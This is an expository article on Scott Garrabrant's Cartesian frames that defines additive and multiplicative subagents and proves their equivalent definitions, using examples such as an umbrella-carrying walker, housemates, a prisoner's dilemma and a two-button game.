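# Additive and multiplicative subagents in Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames

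## Cartesian frames and the general definition of a subagent

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical description of a choice. It consists of an agent's options, the possible states of the agent's surroundings, and a rule that determines which possible world results from each combination. Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory behind safe AI, proposed the framework in a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong. The sequence began on 23 October 2020, the date of MIRI's *october 2020 newsletter* (2020), and was complete by the *november 2020 newsletter* (2020), a little over five weeks later. Garrabrant, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild (2021) then recast the theory as a paper, *Cartesian Frames*, and discussed what it might offer decision theory and formal epistemology.

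Cartesian frames are older than Garrabrant's work. Mathematicians know them as Chu spaces and have used them, among other things, to give a meaning to the formulas of linear logic. Garrabrant interpreted one side of the structure as an agent and the other as its environment, and raised the questions that follow, such as when one agent counts as part of another. A football team is an agent in a match, but so is each player, whose environment includes the teammates. The framework allows a separate frame for each way of dividing agent from environment, and the subagent relation connects these frames.

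### The frame and its vocabulary

Fix a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and the function · assigns a world a · e in W to every pair. When both sets are finite the frame is simply a matrix, with a row for each option of the agent and a column for each option of the environment. In slides for a talk, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, uses the example of someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

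| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |

The world ur is the one with an umbrella and rain, ns the one with no umbrella and sun, and so on. We call this frame U and its agent the walker.

The matrix doesn't include whether the walker minds getting wet, how likely rain is, or what the walker will in fact do. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild take the agent's free choice from a set of available actions as their most basic building block, and they leave probability and utility to later work. So a frame only supports claims about what the agent *could* do. The agent can ensure a set S of worlds if some row lies wholly inside S. The walker can ensure {ur, us}, which amounts to having an umbrella, but cannot ensure {ur}, because every row has a sunny entry. If a meteor might strike before the walker is born, the matrix gains a third column with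 the same world m in every row, and the most the walker can do about umbrellas is to ensure {ur, us, m}.

A Cartesian frame represents what the agent knows through extra rows in the matrix, rather than through a separate component for what the agent sees. A walker who looks at the sky first can also choose to take the umbrella only in rain (the row ur, ns) or only in sun (the row nr, us).

Defining the subagent relation requires a few more terms. The *image* of a frame is the set of worlds that appear in its matrix. The image of U is all four worlds. A walker who has promised always to carry the umbrella has a frame P with the single row (ur us), so the image of P is {ur, us}.

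The *dual* C* swaps the agent and environment of C, which transposes the matrix. In U*, the rows are rain and sun, so the weather takes the agent's place and the walker's decision becomes part of the environment. This does not imply that the weather makes choices. The dual is useful because every definition about agents yields a matching definition about environments.

Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent*, written C ≃ D, if removing duplicate rows and columns from both leaves the same matrix, apart from labels. Suppose we add a row to U for carrying the umbrella while humming. If W doesn't distinguish worlds with humming from worlds without it, the new row is a copy of (ur us) and the frame is equivalent to U. With a finer W that did distinguish them, the row would not be a duplicate. Garrabrant works up to this equivalence almost throughout, so options that have the same effect on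 the world count as the same option.

That leaves the *morphism*, which does most of the work. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

The function g translates C's options into D's options, and h translates D's columns into C's columns. The equation requires that pairing an option of C with a translated column give the same world as pairing the translated option with the original column. Garrabrant reads a morphism as an interface through which C's agent can deal with D's environment, and also as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. For example, one morphism from P to U sends the promised walker's one row to "umbrella" and each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism from U to P because the row "no umbrella" would need a counterpart in P, and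 P contains no world without an umbrella.

### Three definitions of one relation

Garrabrant introduces subagents in the post *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, and starts from two relations that do not obviously belong together. One is the relation of a component to a whole, as of a football player to the team. The other holds between an agent after a commitment and the same agent before it: someone who rules out an action has in effect been replaced by a weaker agent with fewer options. Garrabrant makes the explicitly philosophical claim that these are primarily one concept, and offers the simplicity of a single definition that covers both as partial support. (Later posts separate them again, as multiplicative and additive subagents.)

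The definition in question uses a special frame, ⊥, pronounced "bottom". Its agent has one option for each world in W, and its environment has a single column, so the agent simply picks the world. With the four umbrella worlds, ⊥ describes a walker who decides on the weather too. The *categorical definition* is then:

C is a subagent of D, written C ◃ D, if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D. That is, for every φ: C → ⊥ there are morphisms φ₀: C → D and φ₁: D → ⊥ such that φ is φ₀ followed by φ₁.

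The morphisms from C to ⊥ help explain what this definition has to do with players and teams. If j is the single column of ⊥, the function h must send j to some column e of C, and the morphism equation then forces g(a) = a · h(j) = a · e. So each column of C gives exactly one morphism to ⊥, and there are no others. The frame U has two such morphisms. The one for rain sends "umbrella" to ur and "no umbrella" to nr, and the one for sun sends them to us and ns.

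Morphisms from D to ⊥ are likewise the columns of D. Take a morphism (g, h) from C to D and follow it with the morphism that belongs to D's column f. The result is a morphism from C to ⊥, and the column of C to which it belongs is h(f). Hence the morphism for a column e factors through D exactly when e = h(f) for some (g, h) and some f. This turns the categorical definition into the *covering definition*:

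A Cartesian frame C is a subagent of a Cartesian frame D, written C ◃ D, if for every column e of C there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D with h(f) = e.

Different columns of C may need different morphisms. Requiring one morphism to reach all of them would be a much stronger condition, and it would exclude most players of most teams, as an example below shows.

*Subagents of Cartesian Frames* recommends the covering version for ease of use and the categorical one for elegance. The version meant for understanding is the *currying definition*, named after the trick in logic and programming of supplying a function's arguments one at a time. Let D = (B, F, ⋆), and let Z = (Y, X, ⋄) be a frame whose "worlds" are D's options, so that each entry of Z's matrix is an element of B. Plugging Z into D gives a frame over the original worlds:

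D∘(Z) = (Y, X × F, •), with y • (x, f) = (y ⋄ x) ⋆ f.

The operation D∘ is a functor, which means that it carries frames over B to frames over W and morphisms to morphisms. By definition, C ◃ D if C ≃ D∘(Z) for some frame Z over B. This means that C's agent plays a game Z whose outcome is an action of D's agent, and that action and D's environment together determine the world.

Take two housemates who go out together, and suppose the umbrella comes along if at least one of them picks it up. As a pair they are the agent of U. The first housemate plays the following game Z, whose entries are the pair's options, u for umbrella and n for no umbrella:

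| | second takes it | second leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **first takes it** | u | u |
| **first leaves it** | u | n |

Plugging this into U gives the first housemate's frame H over the umbrella worlds:

| | second takes, rain | second takes, sun | second leaves, rain | second leaves, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **first takes it** | ur | us | ur | us |
| **first leaves it** | ur | us | nr | ns |

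The second housemate is now part of the environment, along with the weather. The football example works the same way on a larger scale. Z describes only the player and their teammates, while the player's own frame also includes rival teams and referees. Each column of the player's frame pairs something the teammates might do with something the rest of the world might do.

A commitment fits the same pattern with a smaller Z. For the walker who made the promise, Z has one row and one column, and its only entry is u. Plugging this Z into U gives the row (ur us), which is P. Because Z's environment has a single element, nothing moves into the surroundings, and the agent only loses a row.

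To show that the covering definition implies the currying one, suppose C ◃ D in the covering sense. Let Z have C's options as its rows and the morphisms from C to D as its columns, with entry g(a) in the row of option a and the column of morphism (g, h). The rest of the team is then the set of all ways to fit C's agent into D. For each column f of D, the frame D∘(Z) has a column ((g, h), f), whose entry for option a is g(a) ⋆ f. By the morphism equation, this equals a · h(f), so every column of D∘(Z) is a copy of a column of C. By the covering condition, every column of C is copied at least once. The two matrices therefore have the same rows and differ at most in how often each column repeats, so C ≃ D∘(Z).

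The housemates example shows that the construction is less artificial than it sounds. Only two of the four functions from the first housemate's two options to {u, n} belong to a morphism from H to U. One sends both options to u, and the other sends "takes it" to u and "leaves it" to n. These are the two columns of Z, so the set of morphisms recovers the second housemate's choices without any mention of a second housemate. Neither morphism covers H alone, because U has two columns and each morphism can therefore reach at most two of H's four, but together they cover it.

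In the reverse direction, the first case is C = D∘(Z). Each column x of Z gives a morphism from D∘(Z) to D, with g(y) = y ⋄ x and h(f) = (x, f), and together these morphisms hit every pair (x, f). The definition only requires C ≃ D∘(Z), so the general case needs one more step. Given a column e of C, we find its counterpart in D∘(Z), take a morphism that hits the counterpart, and pull that morphism back to C. The resulting h may hit a duplicate of e instead of e. If so, we can redirect h to e at that one point and still have a morphism, because duplicate columns have the same entries.

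### Testing the definition

A stronger agent is not necessarily a superagent. Let R be U without the sun column, the frame of a walker who is guaranteed rain. There is a morphism from U to R that leaves the options unchanged and sends rain to rain, so R's agent is at least as strong in the sense of the slides: it has the same options and fewer possible environments to deal with. But U is not a subagent of R, because no morphism from U to R covers U's sun column, whose worlds do not occur in R. In general, C ◃ D requires every world in the image of C to be in the image of D, because any entry of a covered column equals some g(a) ⋆ f.

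The relation is reflexive, since the identity morphism covers every column. It is also transitive. If every morphism from C to ⊥ passes through D, and every morphism from D to ⊥ passes through a third frame G, then every morphism from C to ⊥ passes through G. Equivalent frames are subagents of each other, so by transitivity, replacing either frame with an equivalent one never changes whether the relation holds. One reader commenting on *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* wished for a line under the triangle, as in ≤, because C ◃ C always holds. The complaint is fair. The relation is also looser than ≤, since two frames that are not equivalent can each be a subagent of the other.

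⊥ is at the top of the order. Every frame C is a subagent of it, because any morphism from C to ⊥ factors trivially through ⊥. Let ⊥_S be the restricted version of ⊥ whose agent can choose any world in a set S. Then C ◃ ⊥_S holds exactly when C's image lies in S.

In reply to another reader's question, Garrabrant gives a sharper test for bystanders, who have a single option and may find any world in S to be the actual one. Such a bystander is a subagent of C exactly when the rows of C that lie entirely in S together contain every world in S. In U, a bystander to all four worlds passes, and can be read as someone in the household who has no say over the umbrella. A bystander to {ur, us} also passes, and is the promised walker. A bystander to {ur} alone fails because no row of U stays within {ur}. This is the right result, since no commitment or division of labour on the walker's side can make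 it rain.

The frame ⊤, "top", is at the bottom of the order because it is a subagent of every frame. Its agent has one option and its environment has none, so its matrix has one row and no columns. There is no morphism from ⊤ to ⊥, since h would have to map the column of ⊥ to a column of ⊤. The definition's condition on every morphism from ⊤ to ⊥ therefore holds vacuously. It is hard to see a fact about agency in this, since no world ever results in ⊤ and its place in the order is a by-product of how the definition is phrased.

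A category theorist in the same comment thread questioned this case. Category theory's standard notion of a part is the subobject. As Cook (2022) explains in *a general theory of sub things*, a subobject of B is an object A together with a monomorphism from A to B, where monomorphisms are the categorical counterpart of one-to-one functions. The commenter worked out that a monomorphism of Cartesian frames is a morphism in which g is one-to-one and h reaches every column of C. Any such morphism satisfies the covering definition by itself, so every subobject is a subagent. The converse fails because ⊤ is a subagent of every frame but has no morphism to any frame with at least one column.

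The commenter also said that the stricter notion captures an agent who has a subset of the options and may be unable to tell some of the larger frame's environments apart. Someone who has committed to staying at home is such an agent if the worlds in W don't specify the weather outside an occupied house, because rain and sun then lead to the same world. The promised walker P is the simplest case, with fewer options and the same environment. So agents bound by commitments still count as subagents under the standard notion.

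The standard notion of a subobject does not cover teams. The housemate's frame H is not a subobject of U, because a single morphism would have to map U's two columns onto H's four. Adding duplicate columns to U would not help, because a single g fixes how the first housemate's choice translates into the pair's choice, and the second housemate can change that translation. Garrabrant's definition lets the morphism change from column to column, so both the team member and the committed agent count as subagents. The commenter guessed that the looser notion might be deliberate, since the post speaks of subagents and not of subframes. The standard notion is just as simple to state, and it separates the two relations that Garrabrant wants to treat as one. The objection therefore weakens the argument from simplicity, but it does not show that the definition is wrong.

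## Additive subagents: the same agent with fewer options

The frame P of the walker who promised to carry the umbrella is the frame U with one row missing. Additive subagents are the subagents that arise in this way. The definition closest to this picture is the *committing definition*:

C is an additive subagent of D, written C ◃+ D, if there are sets X, Y and Z, with X ⊆ Y, and a function f from Y × Z to W, such that C ≃ (X, Z, ⋄) and D ≃ (Y, Z, •), where x ⋄ z = f(x, z) and y • z = f(y, z).

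Both agents face the same environment Z, and the same function f determines their outcomes. They differ only in that the smaller agent chooses from X and the larger one from Y. In matrix terms, deleting some rows of D and keeping every column gives C, up to duplicate rows and columns.

*Cartesian Frames* illustrates the definition with a driver who is choosing a route. The entries are numbers for how much the driver likes each outcome:

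| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If we delete the bottom row, we get the frame of a driver who has committed not to take the country road. A driver who commits to the highway has only the row (5 5 5). Its three columns are identical, so this frame is equivalent to one with a single entry. The weather still varies, but it no longer affects which world results.

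The word "commitment" is an interpretation, because the definition of an additive subagent has no before and after. The paper first introduces the two driver frames in the opposite order, with a driver who knows the seaside route and the highway and then discovers the country road. The smaller frame is an additive subagent of the larger one in both stories. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who summarised Garrabrant's sequence in the Alignment Newsletter, points out that Cartesian frames have no intrinsic notion of time. They don't represent deliberation either. In Garrabrant's post *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, a student decides not to copy someone else's test answers, which removes a row that guaranteed an A+. The matrices would be the same if a new seating plan had made copying impossible.

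### The operation Commit

We can delete rows from any frame C = (A, E, ·). For a subset B of A, Commit^B(C) keeps the rows in B, and Commit^∖B(C) keeps the rows outside B. Both keep all the columns of C and leave the remaining entries unchanged. Every additive subagent of C is equivalent to Commit^B(C) for some B. This holds even though the committing definition lets us replace C with an equivalent frame before deleting rows, because each row of that frame matches a row of C.

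A commitment can leave plenty of choice. Shah describes someone who must decide whether to cook or eat out, and then which recipe to follow or which restaurant to visit. If this person commits to eating out, the resulting agent still picks the restaurant.

Garrabrant also defines commitments by their outcomes. For a set S of worlds, Commit^S(C) keeps the rows that lie wholly inside S, and Commit^∖S(C) keeps all the others. The second operation only rules out guaranteeing S, which is a much weaker commitment than avoiding S altogether. Suppose the walker gets wet only in nr, the world where it rains and the walker has no umbrella. A commitment to the other three worlds keeps only the row "umbrella". But Commit^∖{nr}(U) deletes only rows that guarantee nr, and U has none, so both rows stay.

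### Why the relation is called additive

*Cartesian Frames* explains that additive subagents are so named because adding options to the smaller agent gives back the larger one. Garrabrant's posts also connect the name to an operation on frames called the sum, whose symbol ⊕ comes from linear logic. For C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the sum C ⊕ D has the options of both agents as its rows and the pairs in E × F as its columns. Its entry for a row a and a column (e, f) is a · e if a comes from A, and a ⋆ f if a comes from B.

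*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives the example of Rebecca, who could play chess or use the board as a table and eat lunch. One frame describes her as a chess player, another describes her as an eater, and their sum describes a Rebecca who can do either. Each column of the sum is a pair because the environment needs a response to her chess moves and a response to her lunch. The column is in effect a policy that can depend on which activity she chooses.

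This dependence causes trouble when the two frames are commitments of one agent. Garrabrant shows it with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which Alice and Bob each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. The worlds are Alice's payoffs, 0 to 3:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Alice defects** | 3 | 1 |

An Alice committed to cooperating has the frame (2 0), and an Alice committed to defecting has the frame (3 1). Since the uncommitted Alice can do either, we might expect her frame to be the sum of these two. The sum is larger:

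| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Alice defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

On the intended reading of the situation, the last two columns are *spurious environments*, because Bob cannot copy a move he has not seen. If he moved second and could see Alice's choice, the sum would be the right frame. The extra columns come from pairing each response to the cooperating Alice with each response to the defecting one. More detailed worlds would not remove them, because the four payoffs already identify every combination of moves.

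The sum has too many columns rather than too few because it is what category theorists call a coproduct, which means that any frame with a morphism from each of the two parts also has a morphism from their sum. If we read morphisms as comparisons of strength, the agent of the sum is the weakest agent that is at least as strong as both parts. The real Alice is stronger, since she has the same options and faces fewer possible Bobs.

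Garrabrant's remedy is the *sub-sum*. A sub-sum of C and D is a frame made by deleting columns from C ⊕ D. The rows from C alone must still form a frame equivalent to C, and likewise for D. We write C ⊞ D for the set of all sub-sums.

For the two committed Alices, the condition requires the top row to still contain both 2 and 0, and the bottom row both 3 and 1. The four columns have 16 subsets. The full set meets the condition, and so do all four sets of three columns. Only two of the six pairs meet it: the pair in which Bob simply cooperates or defects, and the pair in which he copies Alice or does the opposite. Smaller subsets have too few entries to include all four numbers. That makes seven sub-sums, one of which is the real game.

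So the two commitments do not determine the agent who could have made either one. No two of the seven sub-sums are equivalent, yet each has the same two committed Alices as additive subagents. The one-row frames show what can happen after each move, but not which result of cooperating shares a column with which result of defecting. Alice's decision can depend on this pairing. In the real game, she does better by defecting whatever Bob does, but if Bob copies her, cooperating gives her 2 and defecting gives her 1. Defecting is better in every column in only two of the seven sub-sums.

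Under the *sub-sum definition*, C ◃+ D if D is equivalent to a member of C ⊞ C′ for some frame C′. Garrabrant calls C′ a *brother* of C in D. The *brother definition* restates this condition by saying that C ◃+ D if C has a brother in D. For example, the Alice who is committed to defecting is a brother of the Alice who is committed to cooperating. Likewise, the walker who promised to leave the umbrella at home is a brother of the walker who promised to carry it.

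An additive subagent can have more than one brother. The driver who gave up the country road has one brother who can take only that road, and another who can take either that road or the highway. With the second brother, the highway appears twice among the rows, but duplicate rows don't matter.

To prove that the sub-sum and committing definitions agree, suppose first that C has a brother C′ in D. Then D is equivalent to some sub-sum D′ of C and C′. Let Y be the rows of D′, X the rows that come from C, and Z the columns of D′. The condition on sub-sums guarantees that C ≃ (X, Z), which is what the committing definition requires.

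In the other direction, suppose we are given X ⊆ Y, Z and f. Let C₀ be the frame with rows X and C₁ the frame with the remaining rows, both with columns Z. Their sum has columns Z × Z, and we keep only the diagonal, the columns of the form (z, z). In these columns the environment does the same thing whichever part the agent's option comes from, so the entry in row y is f(y, z). The diagonal therefore gives the matrix of (Y, Z), which is equivalent to D. Restricting it to the rows in X gives C₀, and restricting it to the other rows gives C₁, so it is a sub-sum and C₁ is a brother of C₀. Because sub-sums respect biextensional equivalence, C₁ is also a brother of C. In the prisoner's dilemma, the diagonal consists of the two columns in which Bob ignores what Alice does.

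### One function and one morphism

The general currying definition describes a subagent as playing a game Z whose outcome is an option of D's agent. The additive version restricts this game:

C ◃+ D if C ≃ D∘(M) for some frame M over D's options whose environment has exactly one element.

For an additive subagent, M has only one column, so it is a deterministic function that assigns an option of D to each option of C, and nobody else influences which option of D results. Garrabrant compares the general case to a nondeterministic function, where the game's environment determines whatever C's choice leaves open.

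The equivalence with the committing definition is easy to see in the matrices. Since M adds nothing to the environment, D∘(M) has the same columns as D, and its rows are the rows of D that appear in M. So D∘(M) is D with rows deleted, up to duplicates. Conversely, given the rows that a commitment leaves, we can list them in a single column and call it M. *Cartesian Frames* gives the full proof in an appendix, which mostly keeps track of equivalent frames.

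The categorical version changes the order of two quantifiers. The general definition allows a different morphism φ₀ from C to D for each morphism φ from C to ⊥. The additive definition fixes φ₀ in advance:

C is an additive subagent of D, written C ◃+ D, if there is a single morphism φ₀: C → D such that every morphism φ: C → ⊥ is homotopic to φ₀ followed by some morphism φ₁: D → ⊥.

The change excludes the first housemate, because covering the frame H took two morphisms. For the promised walker, one morphism covers both kinds of weather.

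The word "homotopic" allows for duplicate columns. Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) between the same frames are homotopic if (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. Morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond to columns of C, and two of them are homotopic exactly when their columns have the same entries. So φ₀ must reach every column of C or a copy of it. Without this allowance, writing the promised walker's rain column twice would break the relation, since one morphism from a frame to U reaches at most two columns. The general definition does not need the allowance, because a different morphism can reach the extra copy.

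To recover the deleted-row description from this definition, let φ₀ = (g, h) and keep only the rows of D that have the form g(a). By the morphism equation, the entry of row g(a) in column f is a · h(f), so each column of the reduced matrix is a copy of a column of C. The condition on φ₀ ensures that every column of C has a copy there. If g sends two options of C to the same row, they have the same entry in every column, so they are duplicates. Hence the reduced matrix is equivalent to C. Conversely, if rows are deleted from D, the morphism that includes the remaining rows in D and is the identity on columns satisfies the condition on φ₀.

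Up to equivalence, the additive subagents of a frame are exactly its subobjects, which also settles a point from the comment thread on subobjects. The monomorphism that makes C a subobject of D reaches every column of C by itself, so it satisfies the additive definition. Conversely, the inclusion of the rows that a commitment leaves is a monomorphism. The frame ⊤ has no morphism to U, so it is not an additive subagent of U.

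### Counting rows and columns

A commitment only deletes rows, so once we remove duplicates from both frames, an additive subagent has no more rows than its superagent. If two finite frames are additive subagents of each other, they must have the same number of rows, so neither commitment removed any and the frames are equivalent.

In general, two frames can be subagents of each other without being equivalent, as another of Garrabrant's examples shows. Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide, while Alice and Bob as a group choose cake or pie. Each frame is a subagent of the other. But only the group is an additive subagent, because Alice's frame becomes equivalent to the group's if she commits not to delegate, whereas no commitment by the group can turn its two rows into Alice's three. With infinite frames, even additive subagents of each other can be inequivalent. Garrabrant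 constructs an infinite frame in which deleting the top row gives an inequivalent frame, and deleting the next row as well gives one equivalent to the original.

Counting distinct columns is a quick way to rule out commitments. If C ◃+ D, then C has no more distinct columns than D, because a single function h from D's columns has to reach all of C's. For example, the first housemate's frame H has four distinct columns and U has two, so no commitment by the pair produces the first housemate. A frame can pass this test without being an additive subagent. The frame whose only entry is ur has just one column, but it is not a subagent of U of any kind.

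## Multiplicative subagents: one part of a joint choice

The first housemate's frame H has more columns than the pair's frame U because the second housemate's choice has moved from the agent's side to the environment's. Multiplicative subagents are the subagents that arise through such a move. The *externalizing definition* makes this precise:

C is a multiplicative subagent of D, written C ◃× D, if there are sets X, Y and Z and a function f from X × Y × Z to W such that D ≃ (X × Y, Z) and C ≃ (X, Y × Z). In both matrices, the entry for x, y and z is f(x, y, z).

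D's agent chooses x and y together and faces z. C's agent chooses only x, so y is part of its environment, along with z. In the housemates example, X is what the first housemate does about the umbrella, Y is what the second does, and Z is the weather. *Cartesian Frames* explains that these subagents are called multiplicative because a team's action factors into its members' actions. Garrabrant's post *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* says that additive subagents have fewer options, while multiplicative subagents have less refined ones. Leaving the umbrella at home is an unrefined option for the first housemate because the second may still bring it.

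C and D must have the same image, because both matrices contain exactly the values of f. The promised walker P fails this test because its image lacks the worlds without an umbrella. Having the same image is not sufficient, though. A bystander with the single row (0 1) has the same image as an agent who picks between worlds 0 and 1, but that agent is not a subagent of the bystander. A morphism would have to send both of the agent's options to the bystander's only row, which is impossible because the two options lead to different worlds.

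### Two players and two buttons

Garrabrant's main example is a game in which each of two players has a button that destroys the Earth. World 0 is the one where the Earth is destroyed, and world 1 the one where it survives. Both players have the same frame, which we call K:

| | other presses | other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | 0 | 0 |
| **refrain** | 0 | 1 |

As a team, the two players have four options, and their environment has a single column because nobody else is involved. Three of the four rows contain 0, so the team's frame collapses to a column with entries 0 and 1, written (0; 1). In the externalizing definition, X is the first player's choice, Y is the second player's, and Z has one element. The team can ensure either survival or destruction, while a single player can ensure only destruction.

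We can also try to build the team from its members, using an operation called the *tensor*, written ⊗. For C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the rows of C ⊗ D are the pairs in A × B, and its columns are the morphisms (g, h) from C to D*. In each column, h turns the second agent's option into an environment for the first, and g turns the first agent's option into an environment for the second. The entry in row (a, b) and column (g, h) is the world a · h(b), which by the morphism equation is the same as b ⋆ g(a). The post *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* compares the tensor to an AI supervisor who controls a mining robot and a drilling robot at the same time.

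In the button game, a player who presses guarantees world 0. So g and h must both send "press" to the column "other presses". The only freedom left is what happens if both refrain. Either both face a column in which the other refrains, and the Earth survives, or both face a column in which somebody presses. That makes two morphisms, and K ⊗ K has two columns:

| | nobody else presses | somebody else presses |
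|---|---|---|
| **both press** | 0 | 0 |
| **only the first presses** | 0 | 0 |
| **only the second presses** | 0 | 0 |
| **neither presses** | 1 | 0 |

The all-zero column is a spurious environment in a two-player game, but it would be correct if there were a third player. Rohin Shah calls this possible player Charlie and notes that a finer set of worlds would settle whether Charlie exists. If W records who pressed, the two players' frames rule out Charlie, and the tensor has one column. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, finer worlds did not help with the sum.

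A larger example in *multiplicative operations on cartesian frames* shows how many spurious columns a coarse W can add to a tensor. Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party. If the worlds record every vote, only two of the 256 pairs of functions that could be morphisms from Jack's frame to the dual of Kate's are morphisms. One corresponds to Luke voting for the party and the other to Luke voting against it, so the tensor of Jack and Kate is exactly the dual of Luke's frame. Suppose instead that the majority decides and the worlds record only whether the party happens. The tensor then has six distinct columns, and four are spurious: Jack alone decides, Kate alone decides, the party always happens, or it never happens. All six would be correct under a voting system in which a coin flip can make one of the three a dictator. After we remove duplicates, Jack and Kate have the same frames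 under both systems, so no operation on those two frames can distinguish the systems.

### Sub-tensors and sisters

The remedy is the *sub-tensor*, which works like the sub-sum. We delete columns from C ⊗ D, keeping a set S from which we can still recover both C and D. Moving D's options into the environment must give a frame (A, B × S) equivalent to C, and moving C's options there instead must give a frame (B, A × S) equivalent to D. We write C ⊠ D for the set of all sub-tensors.

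The two columns of K ⊗ K have four subsets. Both columns together meet the condition, and so does the column without Charlie on its own. The other two subsets don't contain world 1, so neither player's frame can come from them. K ⊠ K therefore has two members, one of which is the actual team.

Under the *sub-tensor definition*, C ◃× D if there is a frame C′ such that some member of C ⊠ C′ is equivalent to D. Such a C′ is called a *sister* of C in D. Under the *sister definition*, C ◃× D if C has a sister in D. For example, one sister of a football player is the rest of the team.

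Some pairs of frames, such as two copies of the umbrella walker, have no sub-tensor. The tensor U ⊗ U has a row in which one copy takes the umbrella and the other leaves it, but no world satisfies both. There are therefore no morphisms from U to U*, so the tensor has four rows and no columns. Garrabrant interprets the tensor as being for disjoint agents, since overlapping agents could make contradictory choices about the part they share.

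To see why the definitions agree, suppose C has a sister C′ in D through a sub-tensor D′. Let X be C's options, Y the options of C′, and Z the columns of D′. The rows of D′ are X × Y, and the condition on sub-tensors gives C ≃ (X, Y × Z), as the externalizing definition requires. Conversely, given f, let C₀ = (X, Y × Z) and C₁ = (Y, X × Z), both with entries from f. Each z gives a morphism (g, h) from C₀ to C₁*, with g(x) = (x, z) and h(y) = (y, z). This morphism is a column of C₀ ⊗ C₁ with entry f(x, y, z) in row (x, y). Keeping only these columns gives D, up to equivalence. Moving Y from the rows to the columns then gives C₀, and moving X instead gives C₁. The case where X and Y are both empty needs a separate check, which Garrabrant gives.

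### Splitting a single agent

A joint choice can involve just one person. Shah's example is Alice, who chose between cooking and eating out. If we treat her high-level decision as part of the environment, the remaining agent carries out whichever plan it receives.

Garrabrant's operation External does this with a partition B of the options A, that is, a division of A into non-overlapping groups. Let A/B be the set of functions q that pick one option from every group. Then External^B(C) has the rows A/B and the columns B × E, and the entry in row q and column (b, e) is q(b) · e. Suppose Alice knows how to make curry and soup, the restaurants are Thai and Italian, and nothing else matters. Her own frame has four rows and one column. If we externalize the choice between cooking and eating out, we get:

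| | plan: cook | plan: eat out |
|---|---|---|
| **curry or Thai** | curry | Thai |
| **curry or Italian** | curry | Italian |
| **soup or Thai** | soup | Thai |
| **soup or Italian** | soup | Italian |

If Alice had committed to eating out, the frame would have two rows and one column. In this frame, the agent instead needs both a recipe and a restaurant ready. With three recipes and three restaurants, Alice as a whole would have six options, while this part of her would have nine.

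The companion operation External^/B(C) keeps the choice of group. Its rows are the groups in B, its columns are the pairs in A/B × E, and its entries are again q(b) · e. In the example, its agent is the planner who chooses between cooking and eating out and leaves the details to the environment. The two resulting frames are sisters in C. *Cartesian Frames* describes them as two players, one who narrows the team's possible actions to a group and one who chooses the action within it.

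This division lets one part respond to the other, so External does not produce every multiplicative subagent. For example, Alice and Bob in the prisoner's dilemma can be treated as one agent with four options. If B groups these options by Alice's move, External^/B gives an Alice whose environment includes a Bob who copies her. The ordinary Alice, who faces a Bob who cannot see her move, is also a multiplicative subagent of the pair, but no partition of the four options yields her frame.

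We can also externalize a property of the world. This groups two options together if they agree about the property in every column. In U, externalizing whether there is an umbrella leaves one row and four columns, which is the frame of the bystander who has no say. Externalizing the weather changes nothing, because both of the walker's options fall in one group. The reverse operation, internalizing, moves a property into the agent. Shah points out that it doesn't always undo externalizing. If we externalize the weather and then internalize it, the walker ends up controlling the rain.

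### Reaching every row and every column

The multiplicative version of the currying definition requires every option of D's agent to be a possible result of the game:

C ◃× D if C ≃ D∘(M) for some frame M over D's options whose image is all of D's options.

The housemates' game has both u and n among its entries, so H ◃× U. The promised walker's game has only u.

To get from here to the externalizing definition, let X be the rows of M, Y its columns and Z the columns of D. Then D∘(M) is exactly (X, Y × Z). The frame (X × Y, Z) has a row for each entry of M. Every option of D is an entry, so this frame is D with some rows repeated. Conversely, we can build M by matching each pair (x, y) with an equivalent row of D. If D has duplicate rows, M may miss some of the copies. In his proof, Garrabrant adds columns to M that contain the missing copies, which only creates duplicate columns in D∘(M).

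The *sub-environment definition* uses the dual. C is a sub-environment of D, written C ◃* D, if D* ◃ C*. The name is a little confusing, since it is D's environment that takes part in the larger choice of C's environment. The definition is then:

C ◃× D if C ◃ D and C ◃* D.

The first housemate is part of the pair, and the weather is part of an environment that also contains the second housemate. C ◃ D means that the morphisms from C to D together reach every column of C. Since transposing both frames reverses the morphisms between them, D* ◃ C* means that the same morphisms together reach every row of D. The two morphisms from H to U together reach every column of H and every row of U. The only morphism from P to U does not reach the row "no umbrella".

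This again leads to the externalizing definition. Let X be C's options, Y the set of morphisms from C to D, and Z the columns of D, with f(a, (g, h), z) = g(a) ⋆ z = a · h(z). Then C ≃ (X, Y × Z), as in the proof for subagents in general, and the same reasoning applied to rows gives D ≃ (X × Y, Z).

Multiplicative subagents and multiplicative sub-environments are the same relation. *Cartesian Frames* proves this by transposing the matrices in the externalizing definition, which gives D* ≃ (Z, Y × X) and C* ≃ (Z × Y, X). This is the same definition with X and Z exchanged, so D* ◃× C*. The factor Y moves from one side to the other, and it makes no difference which side we call the agent. Commitments lack this symmetry because the rows they delete do not reappear anywhere.

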